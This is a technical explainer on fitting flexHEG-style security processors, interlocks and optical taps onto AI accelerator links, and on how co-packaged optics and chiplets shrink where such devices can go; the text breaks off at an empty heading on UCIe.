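# Co-packaged optics, chiplets and external security processors on AI accelerators

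## What an external security processor does and which links it can sit on

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning, together with its memory. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. Developers train and run large models on thousands of accelerators at once, which exchange data over several kinds of link. Some researchers in AI governance want to attach a much smaller processor to each accelerator, or to each group of accelerators, purely for security. This processor would monitor the data going in and out of the accelerators and keep a record. In some versions, it would also stop work that breaks an agreed rule.

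Where such a processor can go depends on how manufacturers put the hardware together. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a package is the sealed unit that holds one or more dies and sits on a circuit board. An engineer can put a device on a link between packages, which crosses a board, a connector or a cable, but a link between dies in the same package has no connection to unplug to insert one. Chip makers are moving links into the package and converting electrical signals to light closer to the silicon, so an external security processor may lose the places where its designers planned to put it.

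### The flexHEG proposal

One detailed proposal of this kind is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which grew out of a concept by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, set two conditions for it. Nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently ruining the chip, even with sophisticated physical tampering, and the people who set the rules should be able to change them without changing the hardware.

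Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, expect major states to hesitate to restrain their own AI developers without good evidence that other states are doing the same. Inspections could supply that evidence, but an inspection thorough enough to convince a rival would also expose national security secrets, and the states are unlikely to find a third party they all trust. A security processor with a published design could take the third party's place by examining the details on site and releasing only a signed conclusion, such as that a model was trained with fewer than a stated number of operations.

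This component is the Guarantee Processor. Accelerators already contain processors that could do some of its work. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite a report that Nvidia puts 10 to 40 small cores on each GPU, some of them with access to everything on the chip. But those designs are generally proprietary, and an auditor from another country would struggle to confirm what their firmware does. A dedicated processor can be small and simple, and its makers can publish the whole design without revealing how the accelerator works. Auditors could then compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne would still like the processor to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 compute blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, which takes about 1/192 of that GPU's computing power.

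Software could do part of the security processor's job sooner. Some CPUs and GPUs can already sign evidence of which program they loaded, and an auditor can check the signatures. But Petrie and Aarne point out that the owner can still run other software that produces no evidence.

A secure enclosure, a barrier that reveals or responds to physical tampering, surrounds the Guarantee Processor and the accelerator. Without one, the owner could bypass the Guarantee Processor or feed it false signals. An enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough when inspectors want to learn what an accelerator has done. When the owner makes a promise about future use, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before anyone can reach the Guarantee Processor, because the owner might decide to break the promise openly. The enclosure can surround one chip, a whole rack or something larger.

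The design is "flexible" in that its rules can be updated. The Guarantee Processor would accept new firmware only if at least *k* of *n* named parties had signed it, so that no single government could loosen or tighten the rules. An owner could decline to install an update, so Petrie and Aarne propose licences that expire. Each licence would set the oldest firmware version allowed, and the Guarantee Processor would block the accelerator if the licence lapsed or the firmware was too old.

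The 2024 memo described checks so self-contained that they would need no chip registry or human inspections. Eight months later, Petrie and colleagues dropped that idea as probably infeasible, at least for early versions, because a chip cannot detect malicious intent and nobody could justify so much trust in a device before it had been widely used. They expect occasional physical inspections and treat automatic enforcement as optional, so some devices might verify without enforcing anything.

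### The interlock

A Guarantee Processor is only as reliable as its evidence, and evidence gathered from outside the data path is easy to doubt. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power consumption. They also consider a device that plugs into a spare PCIe slot, the standard socket for expansion cards, and reads the accelerator's memory. Those readings pass through several components that a sophisticated owner might tamper with. For stronger guarantees, they propose an interlock, a component on the data path itself. In the full design, all data and instructions entering the accelerator pass through it.

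Put together from their account of the interlock and of its encryption, a job would run roughly as follows:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which. Each Guarantee Processor reads the declaration and finds the public keys of the devices it will send to, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority for approval.
2. Each Guarantee Processor generates a random session key, encrypts it so that only the approved recipients can unlock it, and sends it to them.
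3. When data arrives, the interlock decrypts it with the sender's session key and holds it in a buffer, a small short-term memory that the Guarantee Processor can read.
4. The Guarantee Processor records or checks what the rules require. The interlock then passes the data to the accelerator, or withholds it if the rules provide for blocking.
5. Results leave by the same route. The interlock adds any record that has to travel with them, encrypts the whole and sends it on.

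A lighter version skips the encryption and just reads the buffer, which is easier to build.

Petrie and Aarne work through the example of a cap on the total arithmetic that goes into a single model. Each accelerator restarts with an empty memory, and its interlock takes a new identity and a count of zero. Every message to another accelerator begins with the sender's full log of how many operations each source has done. The receiving interlock adds any sources it lacks and, for those it already has, keeps the higher count. The log has to list sources separately because data can return to an accelerator that has already processed it. Suppose one accelerator does 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and returns it with a total of 3,000. If the first accelerator kept a single running total, it would add the 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000, though the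 pair has done only 3,000. Separate entries avoid this error and add little data. A log of a million sources takes about 30 megabytes, while accelerators routinely exchange gigabytes.

The scheme fails if some messages bypass the interlocks. Petrie and Aarne list hidden bridge devices, which join supposedly separate clusters, among the attacks they expect. A single unlogged connection could make one large training run look like two small ones.

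Four places have been proposed for an interlock. It could be a block of circuitry on the accelerator die, or a nearby chiplet, which is a die designed to share a package with others. It could also be part of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory inside the package, or a separate component that works as a relay or switch on the network. Only the relay or switch is external. Putting an interlock in any of the other three places requires help from the company that designs the accelerator or its memory, before the package is made.

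Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with the network card, which connects a server to the wider data centre network. Third parties can make one, and it can go into hardware that is already in use. Amazon's Nitro system already uses such cards as a security boundary between its customers' virtual machines. Petrie and Aarne foresee a commercial obstacle, because the largest cloud companies have their own custom cards and encryption, which would be costly to replace with a flexHEG version.

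### The links from the compute die outward

The busiest link, which connects the compute die to HBM a few millimetres away, is also one of the shortest. The compute die constantly uses it to read model weights and intermediate results. In many accelerators, the link's wires run through a silicon interposer, a thin layer that joins the dies inside a package. The name is easily confused with *interposition*, which means placing a device on a link so that the traffic has to pass through it. A silicon interposer is wiring that cannot inspect the signals it carries, and its presence does not imply that there is a security device between the dies.

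Newer accelerators also have links between compute dies. *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes Nvidia's Rubin GPU as two large dies joined by a connection that Nvidia calls NV-HBI. The pair appears to software as one GPU, and all traffic between the dies stays inside the package.

The scale-up network is the fastest link that leaves the package. It joins accelerators to one another, usually within a rack. In Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, this network is NVLink, and its connections run from the GPU trays to separate switch trays, which let every GPU reach every other.

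The host interface connects the accelerator to the CPU that sends it work, so it carries instructions as well as data. On the older H100, it is a PCIe link. Rubin GPUs connect to Nvidia's Vera CPU over NVLink-C2C, which has about seven times the bandwidth of sixth-generation PCIe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Rubin also keeps a PCIe connection. Mujtaba lists it as sixth-generation, with 256 GB/s, but ServeTheHome's coverage of Nvidia's talk at the Hot Chips 2026 conference lists it as fifth-generation.

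The network card comes last. It connects to the scale-out network, which joins servers and racks over Ethernet or InfiniBand. In the Blackwell racks that Petrie and Aarne describe, optical cables run from these cards to the data centre's switches. The same racks have a second network for storage and the internet, and a third for managing the machines.

The H100 figures below come from Petrie and Aarne, and the Rubin figures from Nvidia's current specifications for the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack.

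| Link | What it joins | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Compute die and memory, inside the package | about 3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Die to die | Compute dies, inside the package | none (one compute die) | NV-HBI; no figure in Nvidia's specifications |
| Scale-up network | Accelerators, usually within a rack | 900 GB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Host interface | Accelerator and CPU | 128 GB/s (PCIe) | 1.8 TB/s for two GPUs together (NVLink-C2C) |
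| Network card | Servers and racks | reached through the 128 GB/s PCIe link | 450 GB/s |

The NVLink and network card figures are totals for both directions, so a device on Rubin's NVLink would have to handle about 1.5 TB/s each way. Some sources still show higher figures for Rubin. Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack-Scale AI Architecture* (2026) gave 3.6 TB/s for NVLink at the launch in January 2026. Nvidia has since revised its specifications, as Amir reported at the end of October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026). PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian article that lists the old and new values, shows memory bandwidth falling from 22 to 19.2 TB/s per GPU and the network bandwidth of a full rack rising from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s.

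Even after the cut, Rubin's NVLink carries as much data as the H100's memory link did. A device on the scale-up network today therefore has to handle a data rate that was previously found only inside the package.

### Four questions to ask of a link

Whether a security processor can work on a given link comes down to four things:

1. Can someone physically insert a device there?
2. Does all the relevant traffic pass that point?
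3. Can the device read the traffic?
4. Can the device keep up?

An external security processor is easiest to insert at the network card, which is replaceable. Petrie and Aarne note that Amazon fits its own cards in its 72-GPU Nvidia racks. On NVLink, a processor could be inserted at the connectors or switch trays, though Nvidia owns the protocol. An outsider cannot insert one on the HBM or die-to-die links once the manufacturer has sealed the package.

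Which traffic is relevant depends on the rule. If a treaty limits how many racks may work on one model, interlocks on the network cards would catch the relevant traffic, because the racks have to exchange data through those cards. If it limits the arithmetic done within a rack, interlocks there would miss the exchange, because the 72 GPUs can pass data to one another over NVLink without any of it reaching a network card. A device on NVLink would miss the instructions that arrive from the CPU. Because an accelerator has several links, a designer who guards one has to guard the others too or seal them off with the enclosure.

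An external security processor may need encryption keys to read the traffic. Mujtaba notes that Rubin supports confidential computing, a set of hardware features that encrypt data on its way in and out. Without the keys, the processor would learn little beyond how much data passed and when. In the flexHEG design, the Guarantee Processors create and distribute the keys, which avoids this problem but requires the accelerator's existing encryption to accommodate theirs. Decrypted traffic can still be hard to interpret, because each accelerator viewed alone may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, whatever the larger job is. Petrie and Aarne propose that developers declare the operations they are running and that the Guarantee Processor recompute a random sample to check the results.

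Keeping up is a matter of arithmetic, at least for encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the AES-256 cipher takes about 50 operations per byte, and that checking authenticity brings the total to about 75. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations per second. The cost of encrypting a link, as a share of the accelerator's own computing power, is then

share = (bytes per second × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

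This comes to roughly 0.5% for PCIe, 3% for NVLink and 11% for HBM, though dedicated circuits might do better. By the same rule, an external device would need to supply 2.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second to handle Rubin's 3 TB/s of NVLink traffic, which is about a ninth of an H100's total capacity. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network card, which has built-in encryption hardware, handles up to 100 GB/s, and Rubin's NVLink carries about fifteen times as much in each direction.

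Delay also matters, because accelerators sit idle while they wait for data, but it looks like a smaller problem than volume. The encryption method that Petrie and Aarne favour lets the hardware prepare most of the cipher before the data arrives, so encryption adds almost no delay. The authentication code can follow separately. If the volume is still too great, they suggest authenticating only a random selection of the blocks, on a schedule an attacker cannot predict. This cuts the processing many times over, but the data is no longer confidential, and someone who alters a few blocks has some chance of going undetected.

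### Copying traffic and blocking it

A network tap copies the traffic on a link for inspection, and a passive tap cannot block anything. An interlock sits in the path, so it can read the traffic and, if designed to, hold it back. Engineers much prefer taps because the accelerators keep working if a tap fails, and a tap that falls behind can sample the traffic or store some of it for later. An interlock that fails can halt the job, and one that falls behind slows every accelerator waiting on it.

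Whether a tap is enough depends on what the guarantee promises. A complete copy of the traffic may be enough to show that an operator kept to the rules last month, provided that someone will act on a violation. Some of the flexHEG mechanisms need to hold traffic back, which a tap cannot do. In the operation-counting scheme, the log goes out before the data, so an accelerator could keep computing while it sends a long message and include uncounted work at the end. Petrie and Aarne propose declaring an allowance for extra operations at the start and having the interlock cut off the message if the accelerator exceeds it. They also suggest delaying outside data by a few seconds, which would make it hard to disguise one large training run as several smaller ones running side by side.

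However, stopping an accelerator does not always require a device on its data links. Under the expiring licence, the accelerator needs a current licence to run, so an authority could watch the traffic through a tap and refuse to renew the licence of an operator who broke the rules. This response would be slower, because a violation under a three-month licence could continue for most of the three months.

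There is also a political argument for devices that only copy traffic. An enemy might try to take control of a device that can block traffic, and Petrie and Aarne worry that a state could plant a flaw in the system to sabotage a rival's accelerators. A government that refuses to put a foreign-approved off switch in its data centres might still accept a device that only copies traffic. Petrie and colleagues similarly argue that verification without enforcement would give states no new coercive power.

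## How co-packaged optics change the link leaving the chip

Data leaves a die as a rapidly changing voltage on many parallel lanes, and the faster the voltage changes, the more copper weakens it. At 224 Gb/s per lane, a plain copper cable works over about one metre (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*). That is enough for NVLink inside a rack. Links between racks run over glass fibre, so somewhere between the die and the fibre, a component called an optical engine has to convert the data to light.

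Manufacturers are moving the optical engine closer to the die, so less of the link carries an electrical signal that an outsider could reach. This matters for an interlock because digital circuits cannot store or check light directly.

### From the die to the fibre

In most data centres today, the optical engine is inside a pluggable transceiver, a small module that slides into a metal cage at the front of a switch or server. An outgoing bit starts at a transmitter circuit on the die. It goes down through the package into the circuit board and crosses 15 to 30 cm of copper (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026, *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*). It enters the module, where a digital signal processor (DSP) repairs the damage from the copper. A driver circuit strengthens the signal, and a modulator uses it to vary the brightness of a laser beam. At the far end, a photodetector turns the light back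 into a current and the same steps run in reverse.

Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the electrical loss in the copper at up to 22 decibels (dB) for a 200 Gb/s lane. Each 10 dB of loss cuts the signal's power by a factor of ten, so at 22 dB less than 1% of the power reaches the module.

A pluggable transceiver is a good place for a third party to put a security processor. Many companies make these transceivers to common standards, and a technician can swap one in seconds without opening the machine. The processor would read or block data inside the transceiver, where the data is already in electrical form. The main constraints would be space and heat, since the DSP alone uses about half of the module's power.

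Near-package optics put the optical engine on its own small substrate beside the chip's package. Definitions vary, but in Patel and colleagues' definition, the engine sits in a socket and a technician can remove it. The electrical signal still leaves the package and travels through copper, usually for a few centimetres. An outsider could in principle build a replacement engine for the socket, but would need the chip maker's electrical and mechanical specifications.

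Those specifications are public for one design. OIF's *Implementation Agreement for a 3.2Tb/s Co-Packaged (CPO) Module* (2023), from an industry body for optical networking, sets the size, pins and socket of a module that sits next to a switch chip. The agreement calls this module co-packaged even though the module is removable, so you cannot tell from that label alone whether an outsider can reach a product's electrical signal. The agreement also defines a copper cable version for the same site, which carries the electrical lanes to the front panel. A security processor could be placed on those cables.

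In co-packaged optics proper, the engine shares a package with the die. The copper path shrinks to tens of millimetres, or a few millimetres if the engine sits on the silicon interposer, and the DSP in the module disappears. Nvidia puts the electrical loss at about 4 dB, which leaves 40% of the signal. The 18 dB improvement is a factor of 63, which matches the "63X signal integrity" that Nvidia's head of networking advertised in *Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories* (Shainer, 2025). The electrical path has no connector, and an outsider can reach only the fibre.

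| | Pluggable | Near-package | Co-packaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical path | 15–30 cm | usually a few centimetres | tens of millimetres or less |
| Parts between die and fibre | package, board, cage connector, DSP, optical engine | package, short copper link, socket, optical engine | package wiring, optical engine |
| Energy of the optics and laser | 16–21 pJ/bit | 5–6 pJ/bit | about 7 pJ/bit |
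| Where an outsider could insert a device | at the cage, inside the module, on the fibre | at the socket, with the specifications; on the fibre | on the fibre |

One picojoule per bit (pJ/bit) is one watt for every terabit per second. The lower pluggable figure comes from Bernadskiy and colleagues, and the higher one follows from Patel and colleagues' estimate that an 800 Gb/s transceiver draws 16 to 17 W. Patel and colleagues also estimated the near-package figure, for Nvidia's Quantum-X switch, whose optical engines are removable. For co-packaged optics, they cite Meta's measurement of 5.4 W per 800 Gb/s on a Broadcom switch. The near-package figure is slightly lower only because the products differ, and co-packaging still has the advantage of a shorter distance between the chip and the optics.

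None of these figures includes the circuits on the die that drive the copper. Bernadskiy and colleagues add 5 pJ/bit for those circuits in every arrangement, which gives 21 pJ/bit for an ordinary pluggable, 13 for a linear pluggable (a transceiver without a DSP) and 12 for co-packaged optics. On these numbers, a linear pluggable would provide nearly all of the energy saving and still be a removable module. However, Bernadskiy and colleagues work for Lightmatter, which sells a rival to conventional co-packaged optics. Their 5 pJ/bit also assumes circuits built for a long copper path, and a designer who knew the path was short could use weaker ones.

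The other reason to co-package optics is to save space. A common pluggable format takes up more than 2,000 square millimetres, and an accelerator would need many of them. But Patel and colleagues judge that Nvidia's Spectrum-X engines do not fit more bandwidth along the edge of the chip than pluggables already allow. The density argument for co-packaging therefore depends on later generations of engine.

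### TSMC's COUPE process and Nvidia's photonic switches

Nvidia's optical engines come from a TSMC process called COUPE (Compact Universal Photonic Engine). Each engine stacks a photonic die, which holds the modulators, detectors and light-guiding channels, with an electronic die, which holds the drivers and amplifiers. TSMC joins them with SoIC, the stacking technology described in 3D InCites' *IFTLE 642 TSMC Advanced Co-Packaged Optics Integrated CoWoS and COUPE* (2025). SoIC needs no solder bumps between the dies, and Patel and colleagues report that this gives more than 23 times the bandwidth density of a bumped engine at the same power. In the version Nvidia prefers, light enters and leaves through the top of the stack, via tiny lenses and a block that aligns the fibres.

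Patel and colleagues say that TSMC makes the photonic die on an old 65 nm process and the electronic die on a much newer one. DatacenterDynamics' *TSMC partners with Ansys, Synopsys, and Cadence to boost silicon photonics program* gives 65 nm for the electronic die instead. The first account is more plausible, because smaller features improve electronics but not optical parts. A modern electronic die also has room for control logic, so it could conceivably host security functions.

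COUPE is TSMC's method for building an optical engine, which can go in different places. TSMC planned the first engine for a pluggable transceiver. It plans to put later ones on the package substrate and eventually on the interposer, where one engine could carry up to 12.8 Tb/s.

Nvidia's Quantum-X Q3450 InfiniBand switch has four switch chips. Nvidia describes six removable sub-assemblies around each chip, each containing three COUPE engines. Every engine has eight fibres for sending, eight for receiving and two that bring in laser light. The fibres run through the chassis to 144 connectors on the front panel, each serving an 800 Gb/s port. Lockwood's *Spectrum-X Photonics* reports that Lambda, a cloud company, was among the first to put the switch into production, in June 2026.

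The wiring between the engines and the front panel affects where a tap should go. Each port has four 200 Gb/s lanes, each leading to a different switch chip, and the switch spreads the port's data across all four. A tap on one engine's fibres would therefore catch at most a quarter of any port's data, while a tap at the port's front connector would catch all of it.

Spectrum-X, the Ethernet counterpart, is closer to the strict meaning of co-packaged. Nvidia solders 3.2 Tb/s engines onto the substrate around a 102.4 Tb/s switch chip. The switch needs 32 engines, but Patel and colleagues count 36. The extra four are spares, because a soldered engine is hard to replace. An outsider could have proposed a different engine for the Quantum-X socket, but has no such option with Spectrum-X. Both switches still have detachable fibre connectors.

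### Optics beside the switch and optics beside the accelerator

Quantum-X and Spectrum-X are scale-out network switches, and they change only the switch end of the link. The accelerator still sends its data through a replaceable network card, so the interlock that Petrie and Aarne would build first is unaffected. But the operator loses the pluggable positions on the switch, such as the 72 transceiver cages on the version of the Q3450 with ordinary optics. On a link between two photonic switches, neither end has a pluggable module, so the fibre is the only place left to add a security device.

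Co-packaging the optics does not have to change the optical signal. OIF's module sends and receives the same standard signals as a pluggable transceiver, so the two can sit at opposite ends of one fibre, and a tap built to read one could also read the other.

Optics in the accelerator's own package have a larger effect because they replace the scale-up connection. Tom's Hardware's *Industry's first TSMC COUPE-based optical connectivity solution for next-gen AI chips displayed* describes a design by Ayar Labs and Alchip that would give an accelerator up to 100 Tb/s of optical bandwidth. According to Patel and colleagues, eight optical engines surround two large compute dies and connect to them through UCIe, a standard for links inside a package. Only fibre leaves the other side of the engines. Lightmatter goes further and puts the photonic layer underneath the processor, so the electrical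 signal travels less than a tenth of a millimetre before it becomes light.

With a package like this, the data that now crosses NVLink's copper connectors would never appear outside it as an electrical signal. The board would still supply power, and would still carry the host interface unless the designer moved that to fibre too.

Optical scale-up networks can also use pluggable modules instead of co-packaged optics. Bernadskiy and colleagues point to Huawei's CloudMatrix, which connects up to 384 accelerators this way through a fully optical scale-up network. Huawei accepted the higher power consumption, and a third party can still reach every module.

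### Copying the light

An outsider who can reach only the fibre can still copy what it carries by inserting a splitter, a small piece of glass that divides incoming light between two outputs. One output continues to the original receiver and the other goes to the tap. The splitter needs no power and works the same way whatever data the light carries.

The cost is brightness. If a fraction *f* of the light continues, the loss on the through path is

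loss in dB = −10 × log₁₀(*f*)

An ideal 50/50 splitter reduces signal power by 3.0 dB, and an ideal 90/10 splitter by 0.46 dB. Real splitters lose slightly more, and the connectors that join them to the fibre add to the loss.

A link can tolerate this only if the loss fits within its optical budget, which is how much light can be lost between transmitter and receiver before errors become too frequent. Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane*, put the channel loss in two common data centre standards, DR4 and FR4, at 4 to 6 dB. This allowance covers all the fibre and connectors on the link, so a splitter can use only what remains after their losses.

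Take a 100-metre link with two connectors, and assume that each connector loses 0.5 dB and the fibre 0.4 dB per kilometre. The link loses about 1 dB. Inserting a splitter adds two more connectors, for another 1 dB, plus the loss of the splitter itself:

| Splitter | Loss at the original receiver | Loss at the tap |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 5.0 dB | 4.5 dB |
| 70/30 | 3.6 dB | 6.7 dB |
| 90/10 | 2.5 dB | 11.5 dB |

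The tap is assumed to sit close to the transmitter, with three connectors in its path. With a 50/50 splitter, the link works under a 6 dB allowance but fails under a 4 dB one. With a 90/10 splitter, the link works under either allowance, but the tap gets too little light for an ordinary receiver. The tap would need an optical amplifier or a more sensitive detector, such as the avalanche photodiodes that Huang and colleagues describe, which multiply the current internally. A 70/30 splitter is a reasonable compromise, though the tap would still need a receiver slightly more sensitive than the standards require.

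A designer could also use a brighter laser to compensate for the light the tap diverts, but the lasers in co-packaged optics already need high power because light is lost inside the package as well as outside it. The laboratory transceiver in *2.5D co-packaged optical I/O chipsets on a SiON/Si interposer* (2026) needs a power budget of about 8 dB to cover losses in the laser coupling, two fibre couplers and the parts that combine and separate wavelengths. Patel and colleagues describe a system in which each laser must supply 24.5 dBm, or about 280 milliwatts, to overcome all the losses. Compensating for a 50/50 splitter would double that, and lasers that run hotter wear out sooner.

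### What it takes to copy or block one GPU's traffic

A splitter can only tap the link passively. An interlock has to hold data until it has finished checking it, and light can't practically be stored for that long. The interlock therefore has to convert the light to an electrical signal, buffer the data, and generate new light for whatever it lets through.

Two cruder ways to stop traffic don't require converting the light to an electrical signal. An optical shutter can block a fibre, and whoever controls the lasers can turn them off. Nvidia puts the lasers in replaceable modules on the front panel, away from the heat of the switch chip. Each module on the Q3450 feeds 32 lanes, or eight ports. Cutting a module's power would stop traffic on all eight ports at once, but it could not single out a forbidden message or stop data that had already passed.

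Nvidia's launch figure for its Rubin GPU was 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, or 260 TB/s for a rack of 72 GPUs. For each GPU, that is 1.8 TB/s, or 14.4 Tb/s, in each direction. Rubin's NVLink runs on copper, but if the same traffic moved to fibre at 200 Gb/s per stream, it would fill 72 streams out and 72 streams in. The current specification, reduced to 3 TB/s, lowers this to 12 Tb/s and 60 streams each way. The figures below use 14.4 Tb/s, as the published power estimates do, and would all be a sixth lower under the current specification.

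A tap that copied both directions would need 144 receivers per GPU. If every GPU in the rack had a tap, copying only the outgoing half would be enough for traffic among them, because another GPU has sent whatever each one receives. That would take 72 receivers per GPU, or 5,184 for the rack. Ordinary 800 Gb/s transceivers have four receivers each, so each GPU would need 18 transceivers. At 16 to 17 W each, those 18 would draw about 290 to 310 W in total, and somewhat less with the unused transmitters switched off.

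A tap on this link would need more than receivers. At full rate, one GPU's outgoing data would fill 108 terabytes of storage a minute, so the tap would have to sample the traffic or reduce it to short digests as it arrived.

A blocking device needs more hardware, because it has one set of transceivers facing the GPU and another facing the switch. Each set handles 14.4 Tb/s in both directions, so the power is

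power = 2 × 14.4 Tb/s × energy per bit

| Connection on both sides of the device | Energy per bit | Power per GPU | Power for 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 5 pJ | 144 W | 10 kW |
| Conventional co-packaged optics | 12 pJ | 346 W | 25 kW |
| Pluggable optics | 21 pJ | 605 W | 44 kW |
| Lightmatter's stacked optics | 3.3–4.3 pJ | 95–124 W | 7–9 kW |

The energy figures come from Bernadskiy and colleagues, and the last row is Lightmatter's description of its own product. A 2024 statement by Nvidia, which Bernadskiy and colleagues cite, provides a rough check on the pluggable row. Nvidia said that pluggable optics would have needed 20 kW of a Blackwell rack's 120 kW budget to run NVLink. Rubin's launch figure was twice Blackwell's, which would bring the power for pluggable optics to 40 kW.

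All of this power goes to moving data in and out of the device, before it encrypts or checks anything. A blocking device on today's copper link would use less than half the power of one on a conventional co-packaged link. Blocking therefore takes more power with optics, even where the fibre is easy to reach, unless the device's optics are as efficient as Lightmatter says its own are.

Delay is also a problem on the scale-up network. Bernadskiy and colleagues put its normal latency at 100 to 250 nanoseconds, compared with 2 to 10 microseconds for the scale-out network. A device that held each message for 100 nanoseconds would therefore increase latency by 40% to 100% on the scale-up network, but by at most 5% on the scale-out network. The added delay matters because, as Huang and colleagues note, in many training steps every processor has to finish exchanging data before any can continue,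 so the slowest link holds up all of them.

### Several wavelengths on one fibre

In the example so far, each stream has its own fibre. Wavelength multiplexing sends several streams through one fibre as different colours of light. Each ring-shaped modulator in the optical engine acts on only one colour.

A group that includes AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI has published a standard of this kind for scale-up links, the Optical Compute Interconnect (OCI). According to Converge Digest's *Optical Compute Interconnect v1.0 Brings NRZ + DWDM to AI Scale-Up* (2026), each fibre carries four wavelengths in each direction at about 53 Gb/s per wavelength, or roughly 200 Gb/s of useful data per direction. Harris, Lightmatter's chief executive, argues in *Wide and Parallel Wins* that fibres and their connectors are becoming a physical limit on cluster size, and that sharing a fibre between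 both directions doubles the number of connections it can support.

Multiplexing would let a tap use fewer splitters but require more detectors. The traffic of one Rubin GPU would need 72 OCI fibres instead of 144, so the tap would need half as many splitters, as long as each could copy light travelling in either direction. But the tap would have to separate the wavelengths and give each its own detector. With eight wavelengths on each of 72 fibres, it would need 576 detectors, four times as many as before, though each would be slower and simpler. The OCI MSA's published roadmap reaches 3.2 Tb/s per fibre. At that rate, nine fibres would carry everything the GPU sends and receives. An inspector could count nine fibres by eye, but a single hidden fibre would carry a ninth of the traffic.

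OCI links can run to about 500 metres, although most will be under 100. At 0.4 dB per kilometre, shortening a link by 400 metres saves only 0.16 dB, far less than a 50/50 splitter would need. Harris calls the link budget "forgiving" at these distances but doesn't give a figure in decibels.

The open OCI standard also helps outsiders because it fixes the wavelengths to within 0.2 nanometres and specifies how the light encodes the data. A third party can therefore build a matching receiver or a blocking device without the accelerator maker's help, but would still need to understand the protocol that runs on top, such as NVLink. By contrast, Patel and colleagues describe the Ayar Labs and Celestial AI systems as "bookended", meaning the customer must adopt the company's complete solution at both ends. A tap on a proprietary link might need the vendor's own receiver.

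### Detachable fibre connectors

Some early co-packaged designs attached the fibres permanently. Intel demonstrated one in 2024, then developed a glass bridge in the side of the package that accepts a standard fibre connector. Nvidia's switches and the Ayar Labs and Alchip design also have detachable connectors. Manufacturers want detachable connectors because they allow the package to be tested before the fragile fibres are added, and because a broken fibre no longer ruins an expensive chip.

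A detachable connector also lets a technician insert a splitter beside the package. With permanent fibres, the technician would have to cut and rejoin them or work at the far end. The work is still delicate. On the Q3450, someone has to open the chassis, remove the fibre unit and thread its replacement through a cassette without disturbing the neighbouring fibres. Dust on a fibre end can also spoil the connection. The switch's front-panel connectors are much easier to use, and a tap there receives all four lanes of a port.

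The owner can use the same connectors to get around a tap. If the splitter is at the front panel, the owner could open the chassis, unplug a fibre at the package and route it elsewhere, and the tap would receive no light on that lane. A secure enclosure would have to cover all the fibre and every connector from the package to the splitter. Placing the splitter right beside the package keeps that run short, but a technician then has to open the enclosure to replace a fibre.

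## How chiplets and UCIe put links inside the package

Accelerators have more links between dies in the same package than they used to, because chip makers now build the largest accelerators from several compute dies. These links stay entirely inside the package, whereas a co-packaged optical link still leaves it as a fibre. Moving data onto die-to-die links makes an external security processor less effective only if the data used to travel somewhere accessible from outside, which it often didn't.

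### Why chip makers split a die

A lithography machine prints a chip's circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto the wafer, one rectangle at a time. In today's machines, each rectangle can be at most about 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². A designer who wants more silicon than that needs a second die. *Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2025) lists this limit first among the reasons for chiplets. Das Sharma, an Intel engineer, chairs the consortium behind the open standard UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express).

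Smaller dies also waste less silicon. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies without any is

yield = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. At an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of 800 mm² dies would have no defects, compared with 73% of 320 mm² dies. Chip makers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part, so the real gap is narrower.

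Splitting a chip also lets a designer choose a different manufacturing process for each die. TSMC, for example, stacks an electronic die made on a modern process on a photonic die made on an older one. Circuits that drive external links gain little from the newest process, so a designer can put them on a cheaper die and reuse that die in several products.

### Bumps, substrates and interposers

A die connects to the package through metal contacts called bumps on its underside. In the cheapest arrangement, the bumps sit on the package substrate, a small multilayer circuit board whose wires run from one die to the next. *HexaMesh* (2022) gives a spacing of 150 to 200 micrometres (µm) for these bumps, and 500 to 1,000 µm for the solder joints between the package and the main circuit board. A silicon interposer has much finer wiring, so bumps on it can be 30 to 60 µm apart. Some manufacturers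 save silicon by placing a small bridge under the edges of neighbouring dies instead of an interposer under all of them.

Halving the spacing between bumps fits four times as many into the same area. On a square grid, one square millimetre holds about 490 bumps at 45 µm spacing but one or two solder joints at 800 µm. A designer can therefore use hundreds of short wires inside the package, whereas a link across the board would need a few very fast ones.

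### The three layers of UCIe

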